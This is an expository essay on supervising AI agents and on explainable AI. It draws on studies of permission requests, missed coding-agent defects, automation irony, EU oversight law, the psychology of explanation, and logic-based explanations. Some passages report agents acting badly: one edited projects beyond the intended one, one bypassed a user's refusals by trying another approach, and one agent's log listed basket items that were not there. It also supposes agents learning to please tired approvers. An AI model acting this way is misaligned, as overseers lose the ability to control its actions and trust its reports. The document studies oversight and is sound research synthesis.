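After the trip she compares the bookings with the card statement, because the agent's log may be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant whose agent was ordering a pizza and side dishes online. The log listed three items in the basket and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

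### Observability, predictability and directability

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) argue that robots can work as teammates only if designers attend to observability, predictability and directability. An agent is observable if people can see its status, its intentions and what information it has. It is predictable if they can plan around what it will do, and directable if they can change what it does. Logs and explanations make an agent more observable, and forecasts make it more predictable. Directability needs controls, such as a pause button or a budget that the manager can edit, because a manager who knows why the agent is about to pay for the wrong hotel still needs a way to stop it.

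*How to make automated systems team players* names only observability and directability as fundamental, and it treats being able to see what an agent will do next as part of observability. It also says that many human-machine teams perform adequately only because the people are resourceful enough to cope with machines that communicate poorly.

Handing over a task also creates new needs. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person with a guide dog. The dog handles navigation, but the person now needs a way to tell it where to go. Similarly, an office manager who books an engineer's trip herself remembers that the engineer uses a wheelchair. Once an agent does the booking, she needs a way to tell it about the wheelchair, and some sign that it has taken this into account.

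People also need situation awareness, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define as perceiving and comprehending the relevant state of the environment. This awareness takes time to build. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, noted that operators of industrial plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An office manager who returns from lunch to a request for approval has had no such preparation, so the request has to bring her up to date as well as describe the next step.

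How much explanation people need also depends on how they share control with the agent. Adjustable autonomy means varying how much control the agent and its user each have. In *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019) argue that explanation is unhelpful when either one has full control. A robot under remote control does only what its operator tells it, so there is nothing to explain. An agent with full control needs no explanation either, particularly if the reasons for its choices are obvious. Explanation matters most between these extremes, where an agent supports a person's own task. Rosenfeld and Richardson call it critical when a person must make the final decision about a patient or a rescue, and merely beneficial when the system would work as well without it.

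The claim about full control is too strong. A manager who lets the agent book whole trips by itself has no steps to approve, but she still has to find out why if the engineer ends up in the wrong part of town. Autonomy is also hard to adjust in practice. Johnson and colleagues, who had worked on adjustable autonomy for years, found it hard to identify what to change and when, because the effects on the rest of the work are difficult to predict. For example, if the manager stops approving each hotel, she saves some effort but loses the chance to notice a wrong address.

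### How practitioners grant permission

Much of the recent evidence comes from software development, where agents already edit files and run commands on people's computers. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Respondents judged requests mainly by how much harm an action could do and whether it fit the task. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read files than to grant other kinds of permission. 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it administrator rights. Two-thirds were less likely to allow an action that did not fit the task. People can judge most of this from a clear description of the action, without knowing how the agent chose it.

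People do not always read the description. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures probably understate the problem, since people tend to describe their own habits generously. Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission requests. Approving requests this often gets people used to clicking yes, though it does not by itself show carelessness, because most requests may be harmless.

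About half of the respondents set rules in advance, but an experiment that Salerno and colleagues describe casts doubt on this remedy. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review the actions. When participants could set a standing rule, they mostly chose "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent made a request. They then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

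Permissions also fail to capture what people mean. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others as well. Another refused several requests, and the agent stopped asking and tried a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that developers let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an approach. For example, an office manager who rejects a taxi payment should be able to say whether she objects to that taxi or to taxis in general.

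Once the agent is running, 69.2% of respondents sometimes interrupt or redirect it, and 52.3% check the result at the end. Some 42.1% sometimes skip the agent's displayed reasoning because they are tired, short of time or overwhelmed by the amount of it. When asked what they would change, more respondents wanted lasting records of the agent's activity (57.9%) and finer control over its access (56.1%) than greater transparency in general (47.7%).

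### Whether people catch an agent's mistakes

Reviewing finished work is often the last chance to catch a mistake. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several recalled that something had to go wrong before they noticed they had stopped checking. The researchers then had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the task's requirements. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

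Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but many of their tests could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

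Participants did not always fix a defect after a test revealed it. They produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed the other two defects without such a test. Experienced programmers did better than beginners, but frequent users of AI agents did no better than infrequent users. To find these defects, participants needed to know what the code was supposed to do and how to test it. An explanation of why the agent wrote the code as it did might have helped some of them notice the missing refunds, but only if they had thought to compare it with the requirements.

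Visible failures made people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Agents that search the web make a different kind of silent mistake. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a browser and shows its steps. In the first, participants used it to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The agent usually could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only half of the people affected noticed. In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

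For the third study, the researchers built a new interface that shows the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it but were only slightly more accurate, judging 37 of 48 answers correctly, compared with 35 of 48 with the ordinary display. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The samples are small, and participants could search the web themselves, which may have narrowed the gap in accuracy. Still, the result suggests that users' confidence is not a reliable measure of how well an interface works.

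How much people delegate affects what they can check later. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues gave 20 professionals at a large technology company the same coding agent and asked them to think aloud while they spent 30 minutes building a model to predict which employees would leave. Participants were told that the data did not record who had left, so they had to construct a substitute for that outcome. Without guidance, the agent tended to build the substitute from the same measurements that the model then used to predict it. This made the model look very accurate even though it predicted nothing of interest.

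Of the 15 people who got as far as building a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw without noticing it. Two participants asked their agents to check the work and still missed it. Participants who made more decisions themselves tended to finish less of the task (a rank correlation of −0.59) but understand the result better (0.73). One designer finished the whole task with two prompts but could not explain how the model worked.

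The results only weakly support the abstract's claim that people who delegated more also produced more invalid solutions. Solutions from participants with a good understanding of their work scored 62% for validity, against 51% for the rest, and the difference was not statistically significant. Experts' average score for understanding was more than twice that of novices, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those three had passed the work to several agents and ran out of time to read what they produced.

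People also misjudged their own involvement. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said they usually would be, and none were more involved. Those most comfortable with delegating felt more confident in their results, which were no better than anyone else's.

### The irony of automation

These studies observed people for an hour or two. Over longer periods, supervising machines may erode the skill that supervision requires. Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave operators with the rest, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. An operator who has only watched for months may handle the controls like a beginner. Yet operators generally take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal running. The first people to supervise an automated plant could draw on years of manual work, but their successors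 would not have that experience.

Monitoring an automatic system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not solve this, since they can copy figures without taking them in. Companies also often install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then expect the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge concluded that if people must follow a computer's decisions in detail, it has to make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is out of control. A coding agent whose work passes every check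 but ignores refunds has the kind of hidden failure she warned against.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goals while supervising an agent that produces plans and messages faster than anyone can read them. They get used to approving, practise the underlying work less, and gradually lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. Developers may then make matters worse by treating approvals as a sign of success. An agent trained on approvals from tired users could learn to produce whatever they tend to approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans.

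The experiments with coding and browsing agents support this argument's claim about poor checking, but there is less evidence so far for its claim about lost skill. For that claim, Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into other kinds of automation, users' accounts of their difficulties, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. They present the training loop as a possibility and do not document a case of it.

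They also answer three opposing views, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as it carries out a long plan. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment gives some support to the view that people will adapt. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. Practice may account for part of the gain, but people apparently can learn to check better when they find out what they missed. In ordinary work they often don't find out, because a silent mistake may go unnoticed for months.

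Mitchell and colleagues point out that explanations help only people who are still paying attention, and that they can increase misplaced trust. They partly agree with those who think that better explanations, reasoning displays and logs will solve the problem. No display can make up for an overseer's exhaustion or lack of subject knowledge.

The last opposing view is that human oversight will become obsolete as developers get better at aligning AI with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on future advances, and that training on human ratings cannot replace oversight while people prefer fluent, agreeable output. Better-behaved agents would make fewer mistakes, but by Bainbridge's reasoning, people would be less prepared for those that remained.

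Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to software and working practices. For example, users could record their own view before seeing the agent's, or regularly do the task without AI. Organisations could limit how long anyone supervises and ensure that the person approving an agent's work doesn't benefit from approving it. They could also plant known errors in the agent's output to see whether people catch them. Bainbridge had reservations about a similar idea, warning that operators would stop trusting a computer if designers deliberately made it fail more often. Planted errors would, however, give people feedback that they don't get from unnoticed mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues report no trial of their proposals with agents.

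### What the law requires

European law distinguishes between the person in charge of an AI system, here the office manager, and the person affected by it, here the engineer who has to stay in the hotel. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people in charge can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop the system. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind barely address whether anyone can realistically do all this at each decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and credit scoring but not travel booking. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European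 Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products.

Article 86 gives people affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation, if the decision was based on the output of a listed high-risk system. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation helps them understand or contest a decision after it has been made, whereas an overseer needs information early enough to prevent a bad one.

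The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a related right, which the EU Court of Justice interpreted in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. MYCIN's users had also found such descriptions inadequate. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the credit agency claimed that this would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the information to a court or regulator, which would weigh the customer's interest in an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy. Such an explanation could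 help the customer challenge her score, but an employee overseeing the system would also need to know how often such scores are wrong and for whom.

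## What psychology says about explanation

Any explanation leaves out most of the facts, and psychologists have studied how people choose which ones to include. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications and drew out four findings for AI. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, pick a few causes out of many, care more about causes than probabilities, and treat explaining as a conversation. Miller argued that AI researchers had mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although the experts who know a model best are poorly placed to judge what would help a layperson.

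### One detour, several answers

Suppose a delivery robot carries medicine from a pharmacy to a clinic that needs it by three o'clock. At half past two the robot reaches Mill Lane, which would take five minutes, but a repair crew has closed the lane until three. The robot takes the twenty-minute river path instead and arrives at ten to three. The clinic's manager asks why it went that way.

If she means "why not the short road?", the answer is that the lane was closed. If she means "why not wait?", that answer doesn't help, because the lane would have been closed whether or not the robot waited. She needs to know that waiting would have made the medicine five minutes late. Both answers are contrastive explanations, which give the reason one thing happened instead of another. The alternative that didn't happen is called the foil, and the right answer depends on it.

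| What the manager wants to know | The right answer |
|---|---|
| Why not the short road? | A crew had closed it until three |
| Why not wait for it to reopen? | The medicine would have arrived at five past three |
| Why did the pharmacy's other robot wait? | It was carrying nothing urgent |
| Why today and not yesterday? | The lane was open yesterday |

People often ask "why?" without naming the foil and expect the listener to infer it, which is hard for a machine. Miller suggests that the machine assume the foil is the normal case, which here is the short road. That guess would not help a manager who already knew about the repairs. If she names a foil, she shows which part of the robot's behaviour she doesn't understand, and the answer can be shorter because it only has to cover the differences between the two cases. Some philosophers doubt that every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel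 and Weber hold that someone who asks out of plain curiosity may want the whole chain of events.

The detour had many causes, including a burst pipe under the lane, the repair crew, the deadline, a charged battery and a dry riverbank. People usually name one or two causes, and they favour the unusual ones. They attribute the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* to its faulty seals rather than to oxygen in the atmosphere, which was also necessary but is present at every launch. People also favour deliberate acts. In one experiment, participants read about an accident on an icy road and thought that someone spraying the road on purpose was a better explanation than an accidental water spill or a storm.

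Blame also affects which cause people choose. In another experiment, a professor and an administrative assistant each took a pen from a cupboard, leaving none, although only assistants were allowed to take them. When asked about the cause of the shortage, participants rated the professor's action more than three times as high as the assistant's. An explanation that follows these habits will seem natural, but it may not name the cause the user can act on. For example, the manager can't reopen the lane but might be able to move the deadline.

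People find causes more satisfying than probabilities as explanations. Telling the manager that the robot uses the river path on 30% of afternoons doesn't explain what it did today. Miller compares this to a student who asks why they got 50% and is told that most of the class got about the same mark. People may even prefer a simple explanation to a more probable one. Tania Lombrozo asked participants to explain a patient's symptoms by one disease or by several. Some chose the single disease even when figures on how common each disease was made the combination more probable. This preference weakened when she gave them the probability of the combination directly.

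Miller's review deals mainly with "everyday" explanations of particular events, which limits how far this finding applies to trust. When the manager decides whether to use the robot for urgent deliveries next month, she needs to know how often it is late, even if that figure would be an unsatisfying explanation of today's detour.

The last finding draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers say what they believe, say as much as the listener needs, keep to what is relevant and put it clearly. People adjust their explanations to the listener. In one study, participants explained why a boy called George had assaulted someone at school. They chose different causes depending on whether their partner already knew about George or about the circumstances of the fight. Similarly, a pharmacist who watched the crew close the lane needs to hear only about the deadline.

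Irrelevant details do harm because listeners assume the speaker had a reason to mention them. Tetlock and Boettger had participants predict a student's grades from the hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. When the researchers added irrelevant facts about him, the predictions became less extreme in both cases. In a later study, the effect disappeared when participants learned the facts had been picked at random. So if a robot's message mentions its battery level along with the road closure, the manager could think the battery had something to do with the detour.

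Most of this evidence comes from people explaining things to other people. It shows which explanations they ask for and accept, but not whether they end up with a correct understanding. Miller describes a study by Todd Kulesza and colleagues of a system that recommended songs, in which explanations that were both accurate and complete gave users the best understanding but took more effort. Shorter explanations can therefore leave people understanding less, even if they prefer them.

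Miller also suggests that a more convincing explanation may sometimes be better than a more likely one for winning trust. That conflicts with the aim of appropriate trust, because a persuasive explanation of the detour would raise the manager's trust whether or not the robot deserved it.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Many people would say the robot didn't wait because it wanted to deliver by three and thought waiting would make it late. People also explain each other's behaviour by what they want and think, a habit known as folk psychology. They do this even with very simple objects. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen, and the viewers described the shapes' intentions, emotions and personalities.

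The psychologist Bertram Malle developed what Miller considers the most complete account of such explanations. It starts from the distinction people make between intentional and unintentional behaviour. If a courier slips on ice, people give a cause. If she takes a detour on purpose, they may cite her reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires that led her to do it. They may instead cite what lay behind those reasons, such as her cautious character, or what made the detour possible, such as a good bicycle. For the robot, the corresponding reasons would be the deadline and its estimate of the delay. The heavy penalty that its designers placed on late medicine would lie behind those reasons, and a battery with enough charge would make the long way round possible.

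People apply this scheme to machines partly because some machines behave as if they had intentions. For Heider, people showed an intention if they tried another way to reach the same end when blocked. In Lombrozo's example, Romeo would climb a wall or knock it down to reach Juliet, whereas iron filings drawn to a magnet would stop at the wall. A robot that finds another route when a road is closed is more like Romeo. De Graaf and Malle argue that people will therefore expect explanations of machines to use the same terms as explanations of people.

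Explaining behavior by beliefs and desires works fairly well for a robot that plans routes on a map. The map serves as its beliefs and the delivery target as its desire, and anyone who knows both can often predict the route. Some agents store beliefs and goals explicitly.

The scheme misleads when the robot's behaviour has another source. Suppose the robot trained in a simulator where every closed road had an orange barrier, and it learned to turn away from large orange objects. A manager who thinks it "knew the lane was closed" will wrongly expect it to turn back at a fallen tree and drive past a parked orange van. She may also assume it knows other things a sensible courier would know, such as that the clinic would appreciate a phone call if the medicine were late. *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (2023) notes that AI systems sometimes fail in ways that people never would, such as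 mistaking a turtle for a rifle, and that people's reliance on them can collapse when they see this.

People's judgements about intentions can depend on whether the outcome is good or bad, even when they are judging other people. Joshua Knobe told participants about a company chairman who approved a profitable programme and said he didn't care how it affected the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said he had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23% said he had helped intentionally. If people judge machines similarly, they may see more purpose in a robot that crushes a flower bed on its detour than in one that happens to clear away some litter.

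Wording can reduce the confusion. Malle and colleagues point out that "she went back because the key is in the house" suggests that the speaker agrees the key is there, while "because she thinks the key is in the house" leaves this open. Similarly, "the robot took the river path because the lane was closed" suggests that the lane really was closed, while "because its map listed the lane as closed" does not. If the map is out of date, the manager can also learn from the second wording that the map needs fixing.

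### Measuring a mental model

The manager who expects the robot to turn back at a fallen tree has a faulty mental model of the robot. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) describe ways to test whether explanations improve users' mental models. They belonged to the psychology team in DARPA's programme. Gunning and Aha report that the programme's evaluation plan included asking users to predict what a system would do, predict how to intervene, and assess its strengths and weaknesses.

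To test the manager's predictions, a researcher could describe 20 new situations, ask her which of two routes the robot will take in each, and compare her answers with what it does. She would get about 10 right by guessing. To test her grasp of the robot's strengths and weaknesses, the researcher could ask where and when it tends to be late and check her answers against the delivery records.

Hoffman and colleagues measure satisfaction separately and define it as how well users feel they understand the system. In their questionnaire, users rate whether an explanation seems complete, for example, and whether it lets them judge when to trust the system. A user may strongly agree that it does and still misjudge when to trust the system.

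Eight students and junior researchers rated explanations of topics such as cruise control and hurricane forecasting to test whether the questionnaire could distinguish good explanations from bad ones. The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30, but the difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The bad explanations were thin, partly wrong and contained irrelevant details, and none was polished but false, so the test showed at most that people can recognise an obviously poor explanation.

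The team also produced a descriptive model of how explanation works. Users form an initial mental model from their first instructions and refine it through experience with the system, including its explanations. A better mental model leads to better performance and more appropriate trust. Hoffman and colleagues present these links as hypotheses, and any of them could fail. For example, an explanation could satisfy the manager without improving her predictions, or improve her predictions without changing which deliveries she gives the robot.

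*Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* criticises the model in which users merely receive explanations, calling it "spoon feeding". It proposes a model in which people explain the system to themselves, try it out, notice where it fails and revise their ideas. This proposal is based partly on a large collection of cases in which people had received explanations of complex systems. In these cases, the distinction between local and global explanations was less clear in practice, because explanations of single events often included general rules, and explanations of how a system generally works often included single events.

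In its presentation to bidders, DARPA said it planned to turn psychological theories of explanation into a computational theory. In principle, a program could use such a theory to work out which explanation a particular user needs. These two published models name the steps and suggest what to measure, but neither provides a way to calculate what to tell the manager about the detour.

### Feeling informed and being informed

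In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people can badly overestimate how well they understand things. They asked participants to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. Participants then wrote step-by-step accounts of how some of the devices worked, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, because writing the accounts had exposed gaps they hadn't noticed. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts such as capital cities and for procedures such as baking, so it was more than general overconfidence.

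The same thing can happen with AI. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes users who rated their own understanding lower after a test of their mental model. In the robot test, one manager might rate her understanding at 6 out of 7 but predict only 11 of the 20 routes correctly, hardly better than guessing. Another might rate hers at 4 and predict 17. A satisfaction survey would favour the explanation the first manager read, although the second manager understands the robot far better. Users would probably rate their understanding more accurately if they made predictions first.

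Even a good mental model may not lead to good decisions. *Beyond Satisfaction* also cites other researchers who recommend judging explanations for human-AI teams by how well the team performs, because neither users' opinions nor tests of their mental models predict well whether explanations help. The second manager may predict the robot's route perfectly but not know whether the clinic can wait another ten minutes for the medicine.

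### When people read an explanation

*Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* warns developers not to assume that people will read explanations. People tend to want one when something surprises them or when they are struggling to reach a goal. Otherwise, they may just want to get on with their work. Miller adds that if a system explains every decision unprompted, its explanations may become less necessary and more distracting over time. For example, a manager who receives forty punctual deliveries a day has little reason to read an explanation of each route.

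*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats reading an explanation as a choice in which people weigh the effort against the benefit. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations failed to reduce overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Some researchers blamed cognitive biases. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that checking the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to check them.

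A simplified calculation shows how this works. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *v* the value to the user of a right answer, and *c* the effort of checking, in the same units as *v*. Suppose checking always reveals the right answer. Accepting the AI's answer unchecked is worth *p* × *v* on average, and checking is worth *v* − *c*, so checking pays when:

*c* < (1 − *p*) × *v*

If the AI is right 80% of the time, checking its answer is worth up to 10 cents of effort when a right answer earns 50 cents, but only a fifth of a cent when a right answer earns one cent. An explanation can make checking worthwhile by reducing the effort it takes (*c*).

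Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people achieved alone in pilot tests. In some conditions it also highlighted its path through the maze, and this path went through a wall when the suggested exit was wrong.

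The first study, with 340 people, varied the size of the maze. Highlighted paths made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, a 50-by-50 grid that took the most effort to solve unaided. The second study added 170 people who received the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right". These were tedious to follow, and participants accepted wrong answers about as often as people who had no explanation. The third study used the largest maze and made mistakes easy to see by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

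The last two studies involved money. In one, 114 participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when solving a maze correctly earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the other, 76 participants chose between a better-paid maze with only the AI's suggestion and a worse-paid one that also came with an explanation. When the better-paid option was worth 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

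The results fit the account well, but mazes are an unusually favorable test of it. Anyone can see whether a line crosses a wall, so the highlighted path lets people check the answer without knowing how the AI works. A heat map on an X-ray does not let a doctor check a diagnosis in this way. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were ideal and that many real explanations do little to help people judge whether an answer is right. Their studies therefore support explanations that make answers easy to check, but do not show that people need to understand an AI's reasons.

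By the same calculation, checking a system that is 99% accurate is worth only half a cent when each right answer earns 50 cents. People would have the least reason to check the most accurate systems, even if a rare mistake would seriously harm somebody else, such as a patient waiting for medicine.

### Making people think first

Designers can also make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Doctors already use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose, and psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 people using a simulated AI to make meals healthier. Participants saw a photo of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. The AI suggested replacements and estimated how much carbohydrate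 each would cut and how similar it would taste. It misidentified the ingredient to remove in a quarter of cases.

Buçinca and colleagues compared three forcing designs with two simpler ones. In the first forcing design, participants saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the second, they made their own choice first and could then change it. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds while they saw a message that the AI was processing the image. Both simpler designs showed the suggestion and explanation at once, and one also showed the AI's confidence when it was uncertain.

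When the AI was wrong, participants using the simpler designs accepted its choice of ingredient 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. With the forcing designs, those figures were 48% and 27%. People working on the same meals without any AI got 49% right, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's bad advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

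Over all the meals, participants got 57% of ingredients correct with forcing and 56% with the simpler designs, and Buçinca and colleagues did not find a significant difference. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that forcing reduced participants' accuracy when the AI was right from about 72% to 67%. Forcing seems to have made people more sceptical of the AI in general as well as better at catching its mistakes.

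Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing helped people more if they were high in need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, these participants chose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing, up from 2%. For the others, the figure rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. Both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing the ingredient to remove, so the gap appeared only in the harder, complete decision.

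Participants rated the forcing designs 2.95 out of 5 for complexity, compared with 2.64 for the simpler designs. They also rated the forcing designs slightly lower for trust and for wanting to use the system often, but these differences were not significant. Across the designs, people who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its interface by customer ratings could therefore end up with one that lets more mistakes through.

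*Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* describes a later nutrition study in which participants saw the AI's explanation but not its recommendation, so they had to reach their own conclusion. They made better decisions and learned more than people who received the recommendation, with or without an explanation.

The 2026 studies of web and coding agents suggest that easier checking and more effort are not always enough. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' clearer display barely improved people's accuracy. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study ran extra tests, but many of those tests could not have exposed the hidden defects.

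## What logic says about explanation

Experiments with users can show whether an explanation helps people, but not whether it is true of the system that made the decision. Logic can test this if the way a model turns inputs into decisions can be written down exactly. A computer can then prove that certain facts guaranteed a decision, or that changing them could have altered it.

### Two kinds of reason

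Suppose a drone returns to base if its battery is low, or if the wind is high and its payload is heavy. Today the battery is low, the wind is high and the payload is light, so the drone returns.

A sufficient reason is a set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. It is minimal if leaving out any of its facts would remove the guarantee. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) introduced minimal sufficient reasons for machine-learning models under the name "prime-implicant explanations". Other papers, including *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), call them abductive explanations. The drone's low battery guarantees a return by itself. High wind and a light payload do not, because with a charged battery the drone would have flown on. The low battery is therefore the only minimal sufficient reason.

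Formally, a contrastive explanation is a set of facts whose change could alter the decision while everything else stays the same. It is minimal if no smaller part of it is a contrastive explanation. The drone would have flown on if its battery had been charged, but changing the wind, the payload or both makes no difference while the battery is low. So the low battery is also the only minimal contrastive explanation.

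In symbols, let *f* be the decision rule and *a* the actual facts:

- *X* is a sufficient reason if *f*(*x*) = *f*(*a*) for every input *x* that agrees with *a* on all the facts in *X*.
- *Y* is a contrastive explanation if *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*a*) for at least one input *x* that agrees with *a* on all the facts outside *Y*.

This definition is narrower than the everyday contrastive question, because people usually have a particular foil in mind, while here the foil is any other decision. The difference doesn't matter if a drone can only return or fly on, but if it could also land and wait, the question "why didn't you land?" would need a separate answer.

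A reason is minimal if every fact in it is needed, even if another reason has fewer facts. If today's payload had been heavy, the low battery would still have been enough, but so would the high wind and heavy payload together. Both reasons would be minimal. The table compares today's flight with two others.

| Battery, wind, payload | Minimal sufficient reasons | Minimal contrastive explanations |
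|---|---|---|
| Low, high, light (today) | {battery} | {battery} |
| Low, high, heavy | {battery}, {wind, payload} | {battery, wind}, {battery, payload} |
| Charged, high, heavy | {wind, payload} | {wind}, {payload} |

The two columns determine each other. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the minimal contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient reasons, and vice versa. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with every set in the collection. The proof uses a result about diagnosing faulty systems that Raymond Reiter published in the 1980s. Joao Marques-Silva, a co-author of the 2020 paper, has since led much of the work on formal explanation.

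The second flight shows why this works. Stopping the drone from returning requires breaking every sufficient reason, because any that remained would still guarantee the return. That means charging the battery and changing either the wind or the payload. Conversely, a sufficient reason has to include at least one fact from every contrastive explanation, because otherwise the changes in that explanation could still prevent the return.

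Therefore, a fact appears in some minimal sufficient reason if and only if it appears in some minimal contrastive explanation (*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, 2022). Researchers call such a fact relevant to the decision. On today's flight, the wind and the payload are irrelevant, although both appear in the drone's rule.

These definitions also apply to models that don't consist of rules. Shih and colleagues used a classifier that calculates the probability that a university will admit a student from four yes-or-no features, and admits anyone with a probability of at least 50%. They converted it into a diagram of yes-or-no tests that always gives the same answer as the classifier. For a student with all four features in their favour, work experience and good grades were enough for admission. Even if the student had applied before and failed the entrance exam, the classifier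 would have calculated a probability of 91% and admitted them.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) defines a global sufficient reason, which for the drone would be a set of features that always determines whether it returns, whatever values those features take. Such a set must share at least one feature with every contrastive explanation of every possible decision. Charging the battery would have changed today's decision, and changing only the wind or only the payload would have changed the decision on the third flight in the table, so a global sufficient reason has to include all three features. To predict tomorrow's decision in every case, an operator has to check all three, even though today's decision depended only on the battery.

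### Shapley values

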